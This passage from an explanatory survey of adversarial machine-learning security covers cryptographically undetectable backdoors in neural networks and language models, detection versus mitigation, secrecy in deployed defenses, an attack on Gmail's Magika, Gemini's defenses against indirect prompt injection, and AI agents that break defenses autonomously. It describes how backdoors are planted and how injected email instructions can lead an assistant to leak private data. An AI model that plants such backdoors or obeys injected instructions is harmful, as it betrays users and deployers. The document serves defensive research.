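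Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that removing a backdoor doesn't always require detecting it. Their method applies when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, which is not the case for images. For a linear function, for example, a user can compute $f(x)$ as $f(x + r) - f(r)$ for a random $r$, so the model never receives the suspicious input $x$.

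*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the signature approach to cases where the customer can see the weights. The backdoor works with any training method, provided the honest trainer also obfuscates the finished network, which makes its code unintelligible without changing its answers. Kalavasis et al. describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

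### Backdoors that leave almost no statistical trace

All these backdoors escape only tests that run in a reasonable time. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) built one that is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer is a random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ and stays fixed during training. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like ordinary pixel values.

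The trainer first picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all 1 or −1. Normally each row of $A$ would consist of independent draws from a bell curve. The trainer instead draws each row so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. Then

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

so the network gives $x$ and $x + z$ nearly the same output.

For example, let $z = (1, -1, 1, 1)$ and let one row of the matrix be (0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4). Their product is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0. That row therefore maps the inputs (10, 20, 30, 40) and (11, 19, 31, 41), which differ by $z$, to the same value, 54.

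The trick is hard to notice because a typical random matrix already maps many vectors close to zero, though these vectors are extremely hard to find. The trainer's method slightly favors matrices with more of them, but their number varies little between matrices. A test with access to all the weights therefore gains an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses $n = 10{,}000$ values into $m = 100$, that is about 0.1, so a tester shown an honest or a backdoored network with equal probability would identify it correctly at most about 55% of the time, instead of 50%. This advantage is small but far from negligible by cryptographic standards.

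The trainer's advantage in producing such pairs grows exponentially with $n/m$. Under standard assumptions about lattices, the regular grids of points behind much of modern cryptography, no efficient attacker without $z$ can find a pair of inputs with outputs nearly as close. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 work never established that its keys gave their holders an exclusive advantage. One of its white-box backdoors was undetectable, but an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

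The new backdoor makes the network insensitive to a change that should have affected its output, whereas the 2022 backdoors make a slight change flip the answer. The new backdoor could still cause harm, for example by making a system treat two different images as a match.

The secret vector $z$ can also prove who trained a model. The owner reveals $z$, and anyone can use two queries to check that the network gives almost the same output for $z$ as for an input of all zeros. After that $z$ is no longer secret, so an owner who wants to prove ownership repeatedly would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the owner knows $z$ without revealing it.

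Bogdanov and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers on planting backdoors in more practical image classifiers. One proves that no efficient test can detect its backdoor, and the other reports that its backdoor withstood several defenses in experiments.

### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

A defender can respond to a suspicious input by raising an alarm (detection) or by trying to answer it correctly (mitigation). In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether one is possible without the other.

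In their game, the defender trains a model $f$ and may also keep some private information, which acts as a key. The attacker receives $f$ but not the private information, and sends back a batch of inputs, which can be arbitrarily unusual. For a defense to succeed, the model must be accurate on natural inputs, natural inputs must rarely raise an alarm, and attacks must rarely succeed. Detection and mitigation differ in the last condition. Detection fails if $f$ makes too many errors on the batch and no alarm sounds. In mitigation, the defender may use the private information to produce new answers, and fails only if too many of those are wrong and no alarm sounds.

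For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a task allows defense by detection exactly when it allows defense by mitigation. A defender who can detect attacks can return $f$'s answers along with the alarm, which counts as mitigation. Conversely, a defender who can produce better answers can compare them with $f$'s and raise the alarm when too many in the batch differ. If $f$ labels an altered cat "dog" and the better answer is "cat", the disagreement exposes the attack, because only one can be right. A secret that lets a defender correct adversarial examples therefore also lets the defender detect them, with somewhat looser error limits.

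The comparison does not work for generative tasks, in which many answers are correct. Two good translations of the same sentence may differ in every word, so a disagreement does not show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Inputs in their task have difficulty levels, and a valid answer to an input at level $k$ is another input at least $\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ levels harder. Reaching a level requires signatures that come only from training examples, so a model trained on 10,000 examples can answer inputs up to roughly level 10,000. An attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model's answers back to it. After about 200 rounds, the model produces an input too hard for it to answer.

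The defender can handle the attack by drawing roughly 100 fresh examples that the attacker hasn't seen, which makes the model just strong enough to answer the hard input. But no detector can spot the attack, because half of all natural inputs are encrypted and the attacker can encrypt the hard input so that it looks like any other. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: signatures that nobody can forge, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, and encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it.

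The defender's secret here is extra data. The result also depends on the attacker having far fewer examples than the trainer, an assumption Kloft and Laskov had refused to make about network traffic.

On some tasks, no secret would help the defender. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Gluch and others prove that every learning task has at least one of three things: a watermark, a defense against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack efficiently produces inputs that look like ordinary data and fool every efficient defender. Their example of a task with such an attack again relies on encryption.

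### Why the proofs don't cover photographs

Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness could protect a natural task such as image classification, and three years later Rusu and colleagues still called it an open problem when they introduced LINAC. A proof by reduction must show how to turn any successful attack into a solution to a hard problem. This is easy for the trusted camera, because a successful attack produces a forged tag, which breaks the authentication code. But an attack on a keyed image classifier produces something like a slightly noisy picture of a cat with the wrong label, and nobody knows how to use that picture to solve a hard problem.

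Learning also conflicts with the properties that make ciphers secure, because a network generalizes by treating similar inputs alike. Bogdanov and colleagues note that cryptographic systems usually depend on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, which neural networks don't easily express, and that small changes to these systems can destroy their security.

Their own result is a partial exception, because the random first layer is a natural part of some networks and provides cryptographic hardness. That hardness stops outsiders from finding two different inputs with nearly the same output. A defense against adversarial examples needs the opposite guarantee, that nobody can find two nearly identical pictures with different labels.

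## Is secrecy still worth having in a deployed defense?

Nobody has proved a keyed image classifier secure, so a company that deploys one has to rely on tests. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if its design is disclosed, so those tests should assume an attacker who knows how the defense works. But the principle doesn't require the company to publish the design. Governments keep some military ciphers secret even though the designers may have built them to stay secure after capture.

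People often confuse whether a defense would work if its design were public with whether the design should be published. A company that withholds its design may count the secrecy as part of the defense's strength and skip testing whether the defense works without it. A critic may take the same secrecy as proof that the defense is weak. The company can avoid its mistake by testing the defense as if the design were public, and then deciding separately whether publishing it would help attackers more than it helps everyone else.

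### What secrecy was worth to Gmail

Google has measured the benefit of hiding parts of a working system. Gmail's malware check includes Magika, a small neural network that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send the attachment to the right scanner. Google had released Magika as open source, and Gmail was running the same weights, so Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) could mount a full white-box attack on one part of a production service in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

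Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. The team, who worked at Google, used gradients to choose which of these bytes to change, and changed only those that don't affect how the file works, such as bytes in comments. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files in common formats. With Gmail's permission, the team then emailed a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the ".pdf" extension first, because Gmail otherwise seems to use the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. They had also picked a file that popular antivirus programs already missed.

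Next they tested how much less effective attacks would be if Google hid more. If Google retrained Magika from a different random start and kept the new weights secret, attacks that changed 10 bytes and were computed on one surrogate would work 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the weights. But training more surrogates would bring the success rate close to 90% again. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads also helped at first, but attackers who trained enough surrogates, each using a different guess at the positions, succeeded more than 90% of the time. This took less effort when they sent probe files to narrow down the positions.

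Adding a secret key worked better. The defended version passes each block of 16 bytes through one round of the AES cipher under a secret key before classifying the file. Full AES uses at least ten rounds, but accuracy fell sharply as the team added rounds. With one round, an attacker who trained 512 surrogate models under other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The AES step takes less than a microsecond per file. Google put the defense into Gmail and published its code, but not the key.

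The 20% figure applies only to transfer attacks. Nasr and colleagues report that an attacker who can query the deployed model directly does better, and that one with full access could still succeed. The 512 surrogates also all used the same kind of scrambling. In the image experiments by Tanaka's and Rusu's groups, keyed defenses looked much stronger when tested with surrogates of that kind than with unkeyed surrogates. Nasr and colleagues accept that attacks from unrelated models might transfer.

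Attackers also aren't limited to changing 50 bytes. In most common binary formats, they can make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of a file without breaking it, and large numbers of random changes can fool even the defended model. The team said they wanted only to stop Magika from being the easiest part of Gmail's malware check to attack, which is a more modest aim than robustness.

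### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Making an attack harder may be enough if most attackers have little patience or skill. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers of machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defenses against adversarial examples low priority.

In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the network had been unsure about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

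That sample can't show how rare gradient attacks are, however, because it contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, while a good gradient attack produces pages that the detector confidently accepts. Apruzzese and colleagues' conclusion about whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on the same group's observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

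Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had come to a similar view by asking what attackers are free to do. Someone who pirates a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer can draw an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers found no compelling example of a real system where an attacker would need to make changes too small for a person to notice.

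This evidence supports secrecy less than it first appears to. Hiding the weights doesn't hinder an attacker who wouldn't have used them, and a secret key can't protect a car from a missing stop sign. Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query. The winners succeeded with 320 queries and the third-placed team with 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing.

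Secrecy helps more against attackers who would use the defense's details if they had them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can collect and learn to recognize. Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors of adversarial examples by tailoring their attacks to each one. Tailoring an attack is harder without seeing the current model, so secrecy gives the defender a better chance of catching up.

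Hidden details also force attackers to send queries, which a service can limit. Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian needed 785 queries. If a service blocked each account after 100 suspicious images, the attacker would need eight accounts, all sending nearly black images, which would be easy to spot. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has early layers for stopping large-scale attacks. It also doesn't give an immediate verdict, so spammers can't quickly learn what works.

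For these reasons, Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. That value is hard to estimate. Of the 88 adversarial machine learning papers they reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave an attack's cost in money. None counted the attacker's working time, which is much of what secrecy is supposed to use up.

### When the secret gets out

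A defense that depends on hidden details can lose most of its protection in one day. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured this for AI agents that read web-shop pages, which a hostile content provider may have altered. The agent first compresses the input as a JPEG or adds random noise to it.

| Transformation | Accuracy when the attacker doesn't know it | Accuracy when the attacker knows it |
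|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The samples were small, but the margins of error before and after don't overlap. About four-fifths of the accuracy under JPEG and more than two-thirds under noise depended on the attacker not knowing which transformation the agent used, and both transformations are among the first an attacker would guess.

A company can't easily tell when someone has copied its secret design, because copying leaves the original in place. The company may go on quoting the old accuracy for months. Outsiders obtained both Cylance's antivirus model and Apple's NeuralHash, and each company learned about the problem from people who chose to publish it.

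Withholding a design also keeps out the people most likely to find its faults. An outsider extracted AI-Guardian's secrets, which its designers had never tried to do. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that releasing Magika made attacks on Gmail easier but also let researchers study a real system and build a better defense. Their case is weak evidence, because they worked at Google and could have had the weights anyway. The case does show that a company can publish a defense's code while withholding the parts an attacker would most want.

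### Testing as if the attacker knew

Companies can use public catalogs of threats to find attacks to test for. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a framework for automated robustness testing, cites a list from the software-security organization OWASP that standardizes categories of threats to AI agents. It also cites ATLAS, a collection from the US research organization MITRE that now includes case studies of malicious agents. A company that uses such a catalog still has to decide how much the attacker in its tests knows about the defense.

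*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's approach for its Gemini models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something that an AI assistant will read, such as an email. When a user asks for a summary of the email, the assistant may send private data to the attacker. These attacks add text instead of noise, but they raise the same question about what the attacker knows. Shi and colleagues prepared attacks against each defended model "to avoid security through obscurity".

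Shi and colleagues first collected attacks that they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on that model, but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to ignore the kind of instructions these attacks contain. They then prepared new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, and the best of these succeeded 94.6% of the time in a test involving calendar entries. The 18% and 94.6% figures come from different sets of tasks, so they are not directly comparable. The training did help in an email test, where the same attack method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% and another method stopped working almost completely. Shi and colleagues concede that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

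They also tested eight add-on defenses for Gemini 2.0 with three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks prepared against the defended model did at least as well as those prepared against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, perhaps because the defense gave the attack search misleading feedback, much as gradient masking does. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and judge the defense by whichever does more damage.

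One of the add-ons was a plain instruction, placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With this warning, the best-performing attack method in the calendar test succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. At least the first figure comes from attacks prepared with the warning in place, so it depends little on keeping the warning secret.

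Google's test was still easier than a full white-box test. The reported attacks used the model's answers, and sometimes their probabilities, but not its weights. That is reasonable for a model that Google doesn't release, provided nobody steals it. Google also published the results without the model, since a company can test a system as if it were public and still keep it private.

### Do AI agents shorten the delay?

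If secrecy mainly delays attackers, its value depends on how fast they work. In 2023, GPT-4 still needed Carlini's direction to write the attack on AI-Guardian. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defenses against adversarial examples without human help. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defenses that experts had rewritten as clean classroom exercises, and 37% of those in researchers' original code.

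An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, explains the procedure. The agent receives the defense's source code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed perturbation budget. It first gets the defense to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends this to a full iterative attack. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Many failures had little to do with security. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have.

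Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model named in the final version, broke 30% of the original defenses, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 37% is probably well below what agents could do at the end of 2026, though nobody seems to have published newer results on the benchmark.

More recent work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents given more than 30 published attack algorithms designed better ones, and it proposes that defenses be tested against at least this kind of automated attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker found failures in days, without a human expert.

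The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had the source code, so their results show how quickly an attack can follow a leak, but not how long an agent would need to work out a hidden defense. *Adaptive Adversaries* comes closer to testing the latter, because its attackers are language models that see only the defender's responses. They succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first attempt, but between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time when they could adjust over 15 rounds. The defenders had no memory of earlier rounds, which made persistence easier than it would be against a service that tracks suspicious users.

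Cheap agents therefore shorten some delays more than others. Reading a leaked design, fixing its broken gradients and writing the attack used to take an expert hours or days, and an agent can now do much of that for a few dollars. But an agent can't make a server answer more queries than the owner allows. Defenders are quickly losing the protection they got from attackers not bothering to study the system, but they still get some from limiting queries and watching for probing.

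Agents also remove one disadvantage of keeping a defense secret, because a company can use them to attack it before any outsider sees it. But an agent's failure to break a defense is only weak evidence that the defense is robust. Researchers had already published attacks that broke several of the defenses in *AutoAdvExBench*, and giving early agents those papers hardly improved their results.
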